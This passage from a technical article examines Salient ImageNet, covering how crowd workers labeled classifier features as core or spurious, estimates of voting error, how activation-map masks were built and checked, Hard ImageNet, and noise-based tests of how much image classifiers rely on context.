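| Main object | 3 | The red area is on the ibex |
| Separate object | 5 | The focus is on a mountain, which is not part of the ibex |

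The pair is labeled spurious by three votes to two. Picking the most common of the three answers would have produced a tie between "main object" and "background". Weighting the votes by confidence would have made the result clearer, with 13 points for spurious and 7 for core.

The workers disagreed about where the red area was, not about whether a mountain is part of an ibex. The area is easy to misjudge when the map has blurry edges and the animal is standing on rock. Seeing images from another class might have settled the disagreement. The feature is probably the same mountain feature that workers judged core for "volcano", and someone who had seen its strongest images for both classes would be unlikely to think it responds to legs. Wong and colleagues showed their workers photographs from two classes for a similar reason. In the Salient ImageNet task, each worker saw the feature only in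 images of one class.

In two other published examples, all five workers chose "main object", once for a feature that responds to the legs of a barn spider and once for a feature of the ruffed grouse. In explaining their votes on the grouse, two workers mentioned feathers and one a wing, while the others wrote only that the focus was on the bird or inside the object. A unanimous vote therefore doesn't mean that the workers saw the same pattern. The label records only where the pattern lies, so a feature that detects feathers and one that detects wings would get the same label.

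The word "highlighted" appears about 1,200 times in these written reasons. The first round collected five reasons for each of its 1,160 pairs, so at most about a fifth of the reasons can contain the word. Some of the others refer to the heatmaps in different words, such as "the red", so the count doesn't show how closely most workers looked at the heatmaps.

### Why the question is about parts

In their first trials on Mechanical Turk, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious. They were following the instructions correctly, because a dog is still recognizable without visible limbs, and the same is true of its tail, ears or fur. Most objects remain recognizable when any single part is missing, so this definition would have made nearly every feature spurious.

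The researchers changed the definition to whether the attribute is part of the object, which makes limbs core. The new question is easier to answer from a few photographs, since the worker compares the red area with the outline of the object instead of imagining a different picture. But the question has little to do with how a classifier works, because a part of the object can be core even if it doesn't help tell the class from similar ones, as with fur on otters and marmots.

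The published definitions do not fully match the question. Singla and Feizi define a core attribute as one that is always part of the object, but workers could not judge "always" from five photographs per feature. Only some purses have the buckle that Barlow found for "purse", but a worker who saw five purses with red buckles would surely have answered "main object".

Wang and colleagues define a spurious cue as one that an image doesn't need to belong to the class and that can also occur in images of other classes. A dog's limbs meet both conditions, so the original problem returns, even though the same paper defines core features as parts of the object. This doesn't affect the labels, because the workers got the same questionnaire as in the first study.

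The first version of Singla and Feizi's paper was titled *Causal Imagenet* and called core attributes "causal". "Core" is the better word because the workers answered a question about parts, not causes.

### A definition in terms of probability

In an appendix, Singla and Feizi also give a formal definition. Let $L$ be the label, $C$ the core attributes and $S$ the spurious ones. Then $S$ and $L$ are independent once $C$ is known:

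$$P(L \mid C, S) = P(L \mid C)$$

Someone who already knows the core attributes learns nothing more about the class from the spurious ones. The justification is the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause and become independent once that cause is known.

Suppose a collection of photographs is half otters and half marmots, and water appears in 90 percent of the otter pictures and 2 percent of the marmot pictures. If only a patch of brown fur is visible, and it could belong to either animal, the probability of "otter" is 50 percent. Seeing water in the picture raises that to 98 percent, so the equation fails. If the whole animal is in plain view, the class is certain with or without the water, and the equation holds.

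The definition therefore works only if $C$ is complete enough to determine the class by itself. In that case, other parts of the animal add no information either. Once a dog's head is visible, its limbs are as redundant as the lawn it stands on, so the equation can't distinguish limbs from lawn. This restates the dog problem mathematically. The researchers also call the definition incomplete, but because it leaves out other confounding factors, and they note that the crowd study doesn't depend on it.

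### Hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to some of the examples. The last column is for the question workers finally answered, and a "yes" there makes the feature core.

| Pattern and class | Can one remove it and keep the class? | Does it add information when the rest of the object is clear? | Is it part of the object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbs, dog | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flower, daisy | No | Yes | Yes |
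| Flower, monarch butterfly | Yes | No | No |
| Mountain, volcano | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mountain, alpine ibex | Yes | No | No |
| Flame, matchstick | Yes | No | No |

When the butterfly and the ibex are easy to see, the definition the workers used changes the answer only for the dog's limbs, not for the flowers or the mountains. It also matters for the mountains when the ibex takes up a few dozen pixels on a distant slope, because the mountain then helps to identify it.

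In one photograph that Singla and colleagues discuss, most of the matchstick is outside the frame, and the robust model classifies the image correctly because its flame feature is highly activated. Reichenbach's principle doesn't apply here, since a burning match causes its flame. But the flame still counts as spurious when the question is whether a feature is part of the object.

Some classes, such as "valley", "sandbar" and "lakeside", are scenes with no main object. Workers judged mountains to be a core feature of "valley", though one could call them either the valley's sides or its surroundings. For "sandbar" and "lakeside", workers judged at least one of the top five features spurious. What counts as background in a landscape is partly a matter of taste, so these labels deserve less weight than those for classes with a main object, such as otters.

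A label can also be wrong because the class name is ambiguous. WordNet has several entries for "plate", and the one in ImageNet is a main course served on a plate. By that definition the food is the object and the dish is the surroundings, so a classifier that recognizes the class by the food is using a core feature. Workers judged a feature that responds to food spurious for this class. The right-hand panel showed the definition, but they seem to have relied on the everyday meaning of the word. Singla and Feizi make the same assumption when they list food among their examples of spurious attributes.

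### How often a majority could be wrong

Errors by individual workers matter more for the spurious labels than for the core ones, because spurious features are rare. Suppose each worker gives the right answer with probability $p$, independently of the others and regardless of whether the feature is core or spurious. The majority is wrong when three or more of the five are wrong, which has probability

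$$e = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}(1-p)^k\, p^{5-k}$$

For $p = 0.8$, the majority's error rate $e$ is 5.8 percent. Most of the 5,000 pairs are core, so even this rate would produce many incorrect spurious labels. If $t$ is the true share of spurious pairs, the share labeled spurious is $t(1-e) + (1-t)e$. The observed share is 12.6 percent, or 630 pairs, so $t$ is 7.7 percent, or 385 pairs. The majority would have found 363 of these and missed 22. It would also have labeled 267 of the 4,615 core pairs as spurious, which is 42 percent of all the spurious labels.

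The result depends heavily on how accurate the workers are.

| Each worker is right | Majority is wrong | Core pairs labeled spurious | Share of the 630 spurious labels that are mistaken | Spurious pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.8% | 267 | 42% | 22 |
| 87% | 1.8% | 80 | 13% | 10 |
| 90% | 0.9% | 38 | 6% | 5 |

The middle row uses the 13 percent error rate that Oikarinen and colleagues measured for clear concepts. Their task was different, so the rate is only a rough guide. In every row, almost all the core labels are correct.

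Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since all five workers look at the same blurry heatmap. If every worker gets nine pairs in ten right but has to guess between core and spurious on the tenth, each worker is right 95 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority vote would be wrong on about 0.1 percent of pairs. In this example it is wrong on 5 percent, because voting doesn't help on pairs where everyone is guessing.

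Workers may also err mostly toward "main object". The red area often touches the animal even when the feature responds to the ground beneath it, and a hurried worker may then choose that answer, as two workers perhaps did for the ibex. If all errors were of this kind, all 630 spurious labels would be correct, and the audits would have missed some other spurious features. The 42 percent therefore illustrates how sensitive the labels are to such errors, and the real share could be far lower.

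The votes could help show how accurate the workers were. The papers don't appear to report how often the five workers agreed, but the data needed to find out are public. The project's website, *Salient Imagenet Dataset* by Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, lets visitors browse all 5,000 features, and Wang and colleagues describe a page for each class-feature pair with the five answers and reasons. If workers were right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, about 26 percent of pairs should have a three-to-two vote and 33 percent should be unanimous. At 90 percent accuracy, the figures would be 8 and 59 percent. Counting the splits would show which accuracy fits better, though it couldn't reveal cases in which the same misleading picture fooled all five workers.

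Some informal evidence suggests that the votes are consistent. Feature 925, which apparently responds to water, was labeled spurious in five separate votes, for "drake", "black swan", "red-breasted merganser", "American coot" and "hippopotamus". Random errors would rarely produce such a consistent pattern. However, these pairs come from a gallery of spurious features, which would leave out any aquatic animal for which workers had labeled the same feature core.

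Asking eleven new workers about each of the 630 spurious pairs would have cost only $693 at the same rate. Under the assumptions of the table's first row, this would have cut the mistaken spurious labels from 267 to about 3, while losing about 4 correct ones. It would not have helped with pictures that mislead nearly everyone, or with workers who misunderstand a class such as "plate".

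## How many features and classes were found to depend on context

Crowd workers judged about one class-feature pair in eight to be spurious, and 357 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have at least one such pair. The counts come from two rounds of labeling. Singla and Feizi covered 232 classes, and Singla and colleagues covered the other 768.

| | First round | Second round | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
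| Classes | 232 | 768 | 1,000 |
| Class-feature pairs | 1,160 | 3,840 | 5,000 |
| Core pairs | 1,000 | 3,372 | 4,370 |
| Spurious pairs | 160 (13.8%) | 468 (12.2%) | 630 (12.6%) |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 (40%) | 264 (34%) | 357 (36%) |
| Classes with five spurious features | 3 | 12 | 15 |

The papers give only first-round and total figures for the last two rows, so the second-round figures of 264 and 12 are the totals minus the first-round figures.

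The spurious pairs from the two rounds add up to 628, two fewer than the reported total of 630, and the core pairs add up to 4,372, two more than reported. So two pairs counted as core in the separate rounds are counted as spurious in the total. Singla and colleagues don't explain this. They may have corrected two labels from the first round, or someone may have miscounted. Wang and colleagues repeat both 468 and 630 without comment. The total of 630 probably matches the released data, since a later check of the activation maps also uses it. The difference changes the share of spurious pairs by only 0.04 percentage points, though the 264 and 12 in the table could be off by one or two.

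### How the first 232 classes were chosen

Singla and Feizi started with a subset of classes because labeling all 1,000 would have been expensive. They chose the classes with the highest and lowest accuracy, measured in two ways. With images grouped by label, accuracy is the share of real otters that a network calls "otter". With images grouped by prediction, it is the share of images called "otter" that really are otters. A network that calls every wet animal an otter would score high on the first measure and low on the second.

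For each measure, they took the 50 classes with the highest accuracy and the 50 with the lowest, using both an ordinary ResNet-50 and the robust one. This produced four lists of 100 classes, with 232 distinct classes in total.

A sample like this could easily have given a misleading rate, but the rate in the second round was nearly the same. If the true rates were equal and pairs were independent, a gap as large as that between 13.8 and 12.2 percent would arise by chance about one time in seven. Pairs from the same class are not independent, so the gap is even weaker evidence that the true rates differ. Differences between the two groups of workers could also explain it.

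In the first round, classes with high accuracy and classes with low accuracy both had spurious features. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classifies 99.4 percent of the training images of "sorrel" and 98.8 percent of those of "black swan", but only 58.7 percent for "titi", a monkey, and 53.5 percent for "projectile". All four classes have at least one spurious feature. High accuracy on a class therefore does not show that a network recognizes it by the object.

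Spurious features are concentrated in certain classes. If every pair had the same 12.6 percent chance of being spurious, the expected number of classes with at least one spurious feature would be

$$1000 \times (1 - 0.874^5) \approx 490$$

and a class with five would almost never occur, since $1000 \times 0.126^5$ is about 0.03. The workers' labels instead give 357 classes with at least one and 15 with five. So most classes have no spurious feature among their top five, while some have several.

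### Backgrounds and neighboring objects

Many of the cues are natural backgrounds. When Wang and colleagues picked five classes at random from those with spurious features, the cues were lake water, branches, water, sky with clouds or lava, and plants. Other cues are objects, such as the hands holding a rhinoceros beetle, the keyboard in front of a monitor, the books in a bookcase and the car body around a wheel. Wang and colleagues describe objects that appear together as one of the most common types of cue, but the papers don't appear to report how the 630 pairs divide between backgrounds and objects.

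Such a division would not mean much anyway, because foreground and background cues are not clearly distinct. The instructions to workers gave a flower behind a bee as an example of background, but Singla and colleagues list the flower feature for "bee" under foreground cues in their gallery of examples. Feature 1556 appears as a foreground cue for "jacamar", a bird, and as a background cue for "damselfly". Both answers lead to the label "spurious", so the disagreement does not affect the counts.

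The instructions had a more serious flaw. Besides the flower behind the bee, they gave water behind an albatross and wires in front of a cougar as examples of things that are not part of the object. Workers later labeled some features of all three classes as spurious, and they may have learned those answers from the instructions. This could have affected only a few of the 5,000 pairs, and the suggested answers were right.

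The same feature often serves as a cue for several classes. The table lists some of the features the papers show. Entries marked "probably" are guesses based on the classes involved.

| Feature | What it responds to | Some classes for which it is spurious |
|---|---|---|
| 595 | Flowers | Bee, sulphur butterfly, monarch butterfly |
| 341 | Probably water | Drake, red-breasted merganser, beaver |
| 895 | Probably food | Wok, soup bowl, crock pot |
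| 961 | Probably sky | Missile, projectile, catamaran, sandbar |
| 1541 | Tree branches | Titi, junco |
| 2025 | Food | Plate, ice cream |

Singla and Feizi use the last two rows to explain how a network might confuse two classes. A titi and a junco (a small songbird) look nothing alike, but both sit on branches, and the branches add to both scores. The last row is a less convincing example of context, because ice cream is itself food and ImageNet's definition of "plate" refers to the meal.

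### Classes with five spurious features

In the first round, all five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". Moayeri, Singla and Feizi name the other 12 classes in *Hard ImageNet* (2022): dog sled, howler monkey, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel.

To find out what these classes have in common, the researchers had workers outline the objects in the images and compared them with the objects in 20 more typical ImageNet classes. The objects in the 15 classes take up much less of the picture and are less often at its center. Some, like hockey pucks and swimming caps, are small. Skis and space bars are long and thin, so a square picture of one leaves a lot of room for other things. Snorkels and balance beams usually appear with a much larger swimmer or gymnast.

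On a keyboard, the other keys take up more space and have more detail than the space bar. For miniskirts, the cue is the wearer's legs. *Hard ImageNet* doesn't name the cue for seat belts, but a participant in the Barlow study recognized one of that class's features as a hair detector, which suggests the person wearing the belt is a cue.

The usual preparation of ImageNet images makes the problem worse because it resizes each photograph and keeps only a square from the center. This cuts off at most a quarter of the object in the typical classes, but often much more in the 15 classes. In those 15, it sometimes removes the whole object and leaves only the context to support the label.

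Size and position don't explain every case. Howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the network relies more on their surroundings because the monkeys' dense leaves and branches and the players' green grass and brown dirt are so easy to recognize. Patios also fill much of the picture, but they usually have furniture on them. One could argue that the furniture is part of the patio, just as the dogs are part of a dog sled. Some of the spurious features for these two classes may therefore result from how the question was phrased.

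Singla and Feizi take the three classes from the first round as a warning that a model can be highly accurate for the wrong reasons. "Space bar" is a poor example, since an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classifies only 59 percent of the training images in that class. ImageNet also has classes for keyboards, and the keys are presumably good evidence for those too. The warning fits "hippopotamus" better, since that class has a water feature and high accuracy.

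### Spurious features at each importance rank

In the first round, the workers found an average of 32 spurious features at each importance rank, with more at the fourth and fifth than at the first three. Besides "hippopotamus", the classes whose most important feature is spurious include "jellyfish", "band aid", "dock" and "bullet train".

Spurious features become more common toward the lower ranks, which suggests that many lie beyond the fifth. If ranks six to ten had them at the same average rate as ranks one to five, labeling ten features per class would double the number of spurious pairs. The number of classes with at least one spurious feature would probably rise less, because these features tend to cluster in the same classes. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has labeled ranks six to ten with the same procedure.

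### Features that are core elsewhere

According to Wang and colleagues, 63.8 percent of the spurious features (402 of the 630 pairs) are core for some other class. For example, the car body that is spurious for "car wheel" is core for ImageNet's car classes.

A good deal of overlap is unavoidable, although Wang and colleagues call this share "staggering". The network has only 2,048 features to fill 5,000 places, so the features it uses must appear in the top five of about 2.4 classes on average, or more if some features never appear. Since seven out of eight pairs are core, a feature that is spurious for one class will often be core for another.

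Removing a car-body feature from the network would stop it from affecting "car wheel", but would also remove evidence the network needs to recognize cars. A repair therefore has to change the feature's weight only for "car wheel". A strong spurious cue can also push an image toward the wrong class. For example, a photograph of a wheel that shows most of the car can be classified as a car because it is also a good photograph of one.

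### What the counts measure

For 357 classes, most of the workers judged at least one of five features of one robust network to lie outside the object. This count, 36 percent of classes, doesn't measure how many classes are unreliable, and the 12.6 percent figure doesn't measure how often context decides a prediction.

One reason is that every spurious pair counts the same, however much the feature contributes. In the toy otter network, water adds 2.0 points to the average otter score and grass adds 0.04. If workers labeled both spurious, each would count as one, although water contributes 50 times as much. Adding up the importance of a class's spurious features and dividing by the class's average score would give a better idea of how much they contribute. This would need no new labels, but the papers don't appear to report it.

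Even a large contribution need not cause errors, since the object may provide enough evidence by itself. To investigate this, Singla and colleagues took classes with at least one core and one spurious feature, and compared the images that the robust model correctly assigns to each class with those it incorrectly assigns to it. They report 324 such classes, but the totals imply 342, so two digits may have been swapped.

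In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had higher values for the spurious features and lower values for the core ones, as expected if context had misled the model. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, so the spurious features helped to separate correct from incorrect assignments. In the remaining classes, more than two thirds of the total, the comparison was inconclusive. A spurious label therefore shows that context contributes to a class's score, but for most classes it doesn't show whether that contribution is harmful. Determining this requires tests of accuracy, for instance with noise added to parts of the image.

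Several spurious pairs can also involve the same cue. "Drake" has two spurious features, and both seem to respond to water. "Soup bowl" has at least three, and some of them probably respond to the same food. All five for "space bar" may respond to the rest of the keyboard. Counting classes avoids this problem, so the figure of 357 classes is easier to interpret than the figure of 630 pairs.

### Why the true number could be higher or lower

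The audit probably misses cues mainly because it is limited to five features per class. It also tends to miss cues that a heatmap can't show, such as a person's gender or race, and any pattern that other classifiers use but the robust network doesn't.

The counts could also be too high, since some features may be in the top five only because the network was adversarially trained. The noise tests by Singla and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained ResNets depend more on context than ordinary ones do, especially when trained with the limit of 3 that the audit's network used. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, had found the same tendency on a smaller set of images.

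The ranking may add to this, because feature importance also includes images that the network wrongly assigns to a class. When the network mistakes a fireboat for an airship because of a cloudy sky, that image raises the importance of sky for "airship".

Voting errors could raise or lower the counts. The sizes of these effects are unknown, so one can't correct the total for them. It is safer to treat the 357 classes as a list of classes to examine than as an estimate of how many depend on context. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, 2023) later applied a stricter test and showed that some spurious features are enough by themselves to make a classifier predict a class.

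## From labeled features to masks on a million images

Workers labeled each class-feature pair after seeing five photographs, but a typical ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images. Singla and Feizi extend the labels to more images by assuming that a feature responds to the same pattern throughout a class. If feature 925 responds to water in five hippopotamus photographs, its activation map should also fall on the water in the next sixty. The map can then serve as a mask that marks the labeled pattern, so nobody has to outline it.

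### From five images to 65

For each class-feature pair, Singla and Feizi select the 65 training images with that class label that activate the feature most strongly, or 5 percent of a typical class. Each image's activation map becomes a core or spurious mask, depending on how workers labeled the pair.

The five photographs that workers saw are not necessarily among the 65, because the researchers chose them by the robust model's prediction, not by ImageNet's label. The fireboat that the model mistakes for an airship could be among the five for "airship" but not among the 65.

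Singla and colleagues argue that the extension should work because ordinary training teaches a network to associate a pattern with a class only if many of the class's images contain it. One of the five most important features for "hippopotamus" is therefore unlikely to depend on a few odd photographs. This reasoning doesn't establish how far down the ranking of images the pattern continues, so crowd workers checked this for both papers.

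### Checking the maps

For the first release, each worker compared two panels of images with heatmaps. One panel showed the five images with the highest activation among the 65, and the other showed the five with the lowest. The worker decided whether the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both panels or different things, or whether one panel was unclear. Five workers judged each of the 160 spurious features. Singla and Feizi didn't run this check on the 1,000 core features.

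For Salient ImageNet-1M, the researchers checked all 5,000 pairs, using the 260 images with the highest activation for each, or 20 percent of a typical class. Workers now saw 15 heatmaps per pair, in three panels of five. The last panel held the five images with the lowest activation among the 260. The researchers drew the other ten at random from the rest and put the five with the highest activation in the first panel. Workers marked any heatmap that looked different from at least three others in its panel, then judged whether all three panels showed the same pattern.

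| Check | Pairs | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 65, spurious | 160 | 152 | 95.00% |
| Top 260, core | 4,370 | 4,216 | 96.48% |
| Top 260, spurious | 630 | 547 | 86.83% |
| Top 260, all | 5,000 | 4,763 | 95.26% |

Singla and colleagues describe the rule for confirming a pair in the top-260 check in two ways. In the main text, a majority of the five workers had to answer "same" to both questions, but in an appendix, at least four had to. The difference matters for doubtful pairs. If each worker were equally likely to answer "same" or not, three or more would answer "same" half of the time, and four or more only 19 percent of the time. The paper reports only one set of results, so it is unclear which rule produced the 4,763 confirmed pairs.

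Spurious features failed the top-260 check almost four times as often as core features. A likely reason is that nearly every otter photograph contains fur, while many contain no water. If 200 of the 1,300 otter photographs show water, at least 60 of the top 260 for the water feature have none. Because each map's highest value is 1, the maps for those photographs still have a bright red area somewhere, perhaps on the otter. The shortage of images containing the spurious feature may also explain why the share of confirmed spurious features fell from 95 percent at 65 images to 87 percent at 260, although the later check also covered more classes and asked workers harder questions.

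A pair can pass even if some of its maps are wrong. If one map in ten highlighted the wrong thing, regardless of its rank, all 15 maps that workers saw would be correct about one time in five. Workers who saw one wrong map might still answer "same".

### Merging and widening the maps

An image may have maps for several core features, such as an otter's fur and its head. To get a single core mask $c$, Singla and Feizi take the highest value of any of these maps at each pixel:

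$$c_{p,q} = \max_{j}\, m^{(j)}_{p,q}$$

Here $m^{(j)}_{p,q}$ is the value of feature $j$'s map at row $p$ and column $q$. They merge spurious maps in the same way.

The masks can have gaps, because a feature's map is used only for the 65 images in the class that rank highest on that feature. The Salient ImageNet-1M test set has 325,000 maps for 226,946 images, an average of 1.43 per image, so at least 57 percent of the images have only one map, core or spurious. An otter photograph that ranks 20th for the head feature and 80th for the fur feature would get a core mask that covers the head but not the body.

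Singla and colleagues noticed that core masks often miss part of the object, so they widen them with an operation called dilation. It replaces each pixel's value with the highest value in a small square around it:

$$[\mathrm{dil}(m)]_{p,q} = \max_{u,v \in [-k,k]} m_{p+u,\,q+v}$$

Here is an invented example with an otter in the lower left of a small grid. These are its fur and head maps:

$$\text{fur} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0.2&0.6&0&0&0\\ 0.5&1&0.3&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{head} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0.1&0.7&0&0\\ 0&0.4&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

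Merging them and then applying one round of dilation with $k=1$ gives:

$$\text{merged} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0.2&0.6&0.7&0&0\\ 0.5&1&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dilated} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0.6&0.7&0.7&0.7&0\\ 1&1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the otter's back is in the second and third cells of the second row, where both maps are zero. Dilation raises these two cells to 0.7, but it also fills most of the fourth column, which contains only water.

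The researchers use $k=2$ and 15 rounds, which spreads high values 30 pixels in every direction. The images are 224 pixels wide and the activation grid is usually 7 by 7, so each cell is 32 pixels wide and the mask grows by about one cell on each side. That seems reasonable for such a coarse grid, but the mask grows by the same amount for every object. A square mask around a bird 40 pixels wide would grow to 100 pixels wide, more than six times the area, and most of it would be context.

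In their noise tests, Singla and colleagues treat everything outside the dilated core mask as context and don't use the spurious maps. This limits overlap between the two regions and makes the tests less dependent on the maps that workers confirmed less often.

### How many images and masks there are

The papers and the project's website give several sizes for the dataset, which count different things.

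| Number | What it counts | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| 52,521 images | First release, 232 classes | Top 65 for any of a class's five features |
| 226,946 images | Test set of Salient ImageNet-1M | The same rule for 1,000 classes |
| 325,000 masks | Masks for that test set | 5,000 pairs × 65 images |
| 1,054,221 images | Training set of Salient ImageNet-1M | The remaining ImageNet training images |
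| 6,405,835 masks | Total on the website | 5 masks × 1,281,167 images |
| 1,238,380 masks | Masks of confirmed pairs, top 260 only | 4,763 pairs × 260 images |

The test and training sets together contain 1,281,167 images, the whole ImageNet training set. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have therefore already trained on the test images, and their accuracy on them is weak evidence of their accuracy on new photographs. The test images are new only to a classifier trained solely on the training part of Salient ImageNet-1M. The test set is also skewed toward typical pictures, because every image in it strongly activates at least one of its class's features, so an otter photograph with weak values for all five features is excluded.

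The total of 6,405,835 masks that Singla and colleagues give on the website includes a map for each of a class's five features on every image, however weakly the feature is active. Only about 19 percent of these masks belong to a confirmed pair and an image in its top 260. The "1M" in the dataset's name refers to these validated masks, which include 1,096,160 core masks on 565,950 different images. Workers looked at 15 maps for each of 5,000 pairs, or 75,000 maps, just over 1 percent of the total.

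Singla and colleagues warn that masks beyond the top 260 may be worse and note that users can set their own cutoff. But when the researchers train classifiers with the masks, they use the maps of all core features for every image, accepting some bad masks to get far more data. The 15 classes with five spurious features have no core masks.

### How well the masks fit

Singla and Feizi acknowledge that a mask may not cover the whole pattern. A spurious mask can also cover too much. In one example from the later paper, the mask is centered on the background but also covers much of the object. Adding noise there would also corrupt the object, so a classifier that relied only on the object could appear to rely on context.

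The crowd checks could not reveal such errors because workers judged only whether the maps showed the same thing, not whether their edges were accurate. If every map of a feature covered an otter's head and half the riverbank behind it, the correct answer would still be "same".

Measuring the fit requires hand-drawn outlines. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, collected them for a dataset called RIVAL10. It has 26,484 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, grouped into ten broader ones such as "dog", "car" and "ship". Mechanical Turk workers first recorded which of 18 attributes, such as floppy ears, wheels or a beak, each picture shows, and then outlined those attributes. Workers had to pass a test before each stage, and the researchers mixed in images with known answers to monitor quality.

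The researchers then compared these outlines with heatmaps of a robust ResNet-50's features. For each feature, they took the ten training images of a class that activate it most and kept the part of each heatmap above half its maximum. They measured how well this part fits the outlined attribute by intersection over union, which is the area both regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. For each attribute, they picked the feature with the best fit and measured its fit again on images they hadn't used to choose it.

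The best feature for dogs' floppy ears had an average overlap of 0.50 on these images. The supplement to *A Comprehensive Study* reports 0.60 for the wheels of cars. If the two regions are equally large, an overlap of 0.50 means each shares two thirds of its area with the other, and 0.60 means three quarters. The workers' outlines had an average overlap of 0.745 with the reference outlines, so the heatmaps were fairly accurate for such a coarse method.

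These results probably overstate the accuracy of the Salient ImageNet masks, because the test paired each attribute with whichever of the network's features fit it best, while the audit used the five most important features for each class. The test images also all contained the attribute, so the overlap doesn't show whether a feature stays inactive when the attribute is missing. Finally, RIVAL10's attributes all belong to the object, so the test gives no direct evidence about masks for water or branches, where such evidence is most needed.

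In the supplement, stronger activation was not strongly related to better overlap for either ears or wheels. Limiting the masks to the top 65 or 260 images may therefore make the pattern more likely to be present, but it probably doesn't make the edges more accurate. The researchers also repeated the supplement's analysis without restricting it to one class, and the selected features did not cleanly separate images with an attribute from images without it. This supports the decision to label class-feature pairs instead of giving each feature one label for all classes.

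RIVAL10's workers earned $0.10 per outline. At that rate, outlining each ImageNet training image once would cost about $128,000 before fees, which makes rough automatic masks attractive.

### Hard ImageNet

Moayeri and colleagues had workers outline the objects in images from all 15 classes without core masks, such as "ski", "snorkel" and "balance beam". The resulting dataset, Hard ImageNet, has outlines for 19,097 training images and 750 validation images. The outlines mark the whole object, so unlike the activation maps, they don't depend on what the robust network learned.

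To qualify, workers outlined one image from each class and needed an overlap of at least 0.65 with the correct outline. The researchers then gave them tips based on common errors and kept checking their work with images whose correct outlines were already known. These images made up 10 percent of the validation images and 5 percent of the training images that workers saw, and the average overlap on them was 0.76. The researchers removed workers who did very badly and had others redo their images. Five workers outlined each validation image, and a pixel counts as part of the object if most of them included it. Most outlines agreed well with the combined result, but a few hardly overlapped with it, so using five workers per image was worthwhile.

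Hard ImageNet is still used as a benchmark. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that objects in Hard ImageNet cover only 14 percent of the image on average.

The researchers used the outlines to remove objects from images and test whether a classifier still predicted the object's label. They removed an object in three ways. The first was to paint its pixels gray, which leaves its silhouette. The second was to paint the whole rectangle around it gray, which hides the silhouette but not the size or position. The third was to fill the rectangle with a neighboring piece of the same photograph, repeating the piece if it was too small.

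The table shows the percentage of images that two networks assigned to the original class. Both networks had been trained on ImageNet, and the researchers then fitted a new final layer to each to choose among the 15 classes. DeiT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

| Network | Unaltered | Object gray | Rectangle gray | Rectangle filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (small) | 96.8 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 81.2 |
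| ResNet-50 | 94.3 | 75.9 | 69.4 | 67.4 |

Random guessing among the 15 classes would be right 6.7 percent of the time. Hiding the silhouette lowers accuracy by only 4 to 7 points, so the networks don't depend much on the shape of the gray area. But having only 15 classes to choose from makes the task easy. A network can pick "space bar" from the other keys alone, because the alternatives include "ski" and "sunglasses" but none of ImageNet's keyboard classes.

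The original DeiT, which chooses among all 1,000 classes, still predicted the missing object more than half of the time in each of the three tests, several times its rate for the 20 classes in RIVAL10. Hard ImageNet is an extreme case, but the effect also appears in ImageNet more broadly. When Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models on only the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, every model predicted the right class more often than chance.

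Removing an object can also leave traces, such as its shadow. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) reports that an object detector still found the object in 20 of 100 photographs from another dataset after an algorithm had painted it out. Excluding those 20 photographs lowered the measured reliance on context by about a sixth on average, but hardly changed the ranking of the 30 models. The Hard ImageNet figures may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

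Moayeri and colleagues also compared the outlines with heatmaps of the regions that matter most to each network's prediction. The average overlap was 0.21 for DeiT and 0.18 for ResNet-50. In some of the worst cases, the heatmaps highlighted the gymnast instead of the balance beam, or the other keys instead of the space bar. The averages are weaker evidence than the removal tests, since a coarse heatmap can't closely fit a thin object like a ski even when the heatmap is in the right place.

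A more basic objection is that these classifiers have to choose some class, so "balance beam" may still be the best guess after someone erases the beam from under a gymnast. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) used the outlines in a test that lets a model answer that the object isn't there. They removed the parts of the input that showed the object, then asked three multimodal language models from 2024, which can answer questions about pictures, whether the object was in the image.

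| Model | "Yes", strong spurious cues | "Yes", weak spurious cues | "Yes", black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.2% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2 | 31.5% | 20.4% | 4.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 45.7% | 34.6% | 0.0% |

All three models reported the missing object more often when its usual surroundings were there. The rates were high even with weak cues, which suggests that the missing pieces themselves confused the models, as Hosseini and colleagues also suspect. Across 100 ImageNet classes, the same models wrongly answered "yes" on unedited photographs that didn't contain the object 9 to 18 percent of the time with strong cues and at most 1 percent of the time without them.

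## Testing classifiers by adding noise to core and spurious regions

Researchers can use the masks to test any ImageNet classifier, not just the robust network whose features the workers labeled. Singla and Feizi add random noise to the masked part of each photograph and measure how much the classifier's accuracy falls. If a classifier recognizes fewer otters when the water is noisy, it was probably using the water to identify them.

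### How the noise test works

For an image $x$ and a mask $m$, the noisy image is

$$x^* = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

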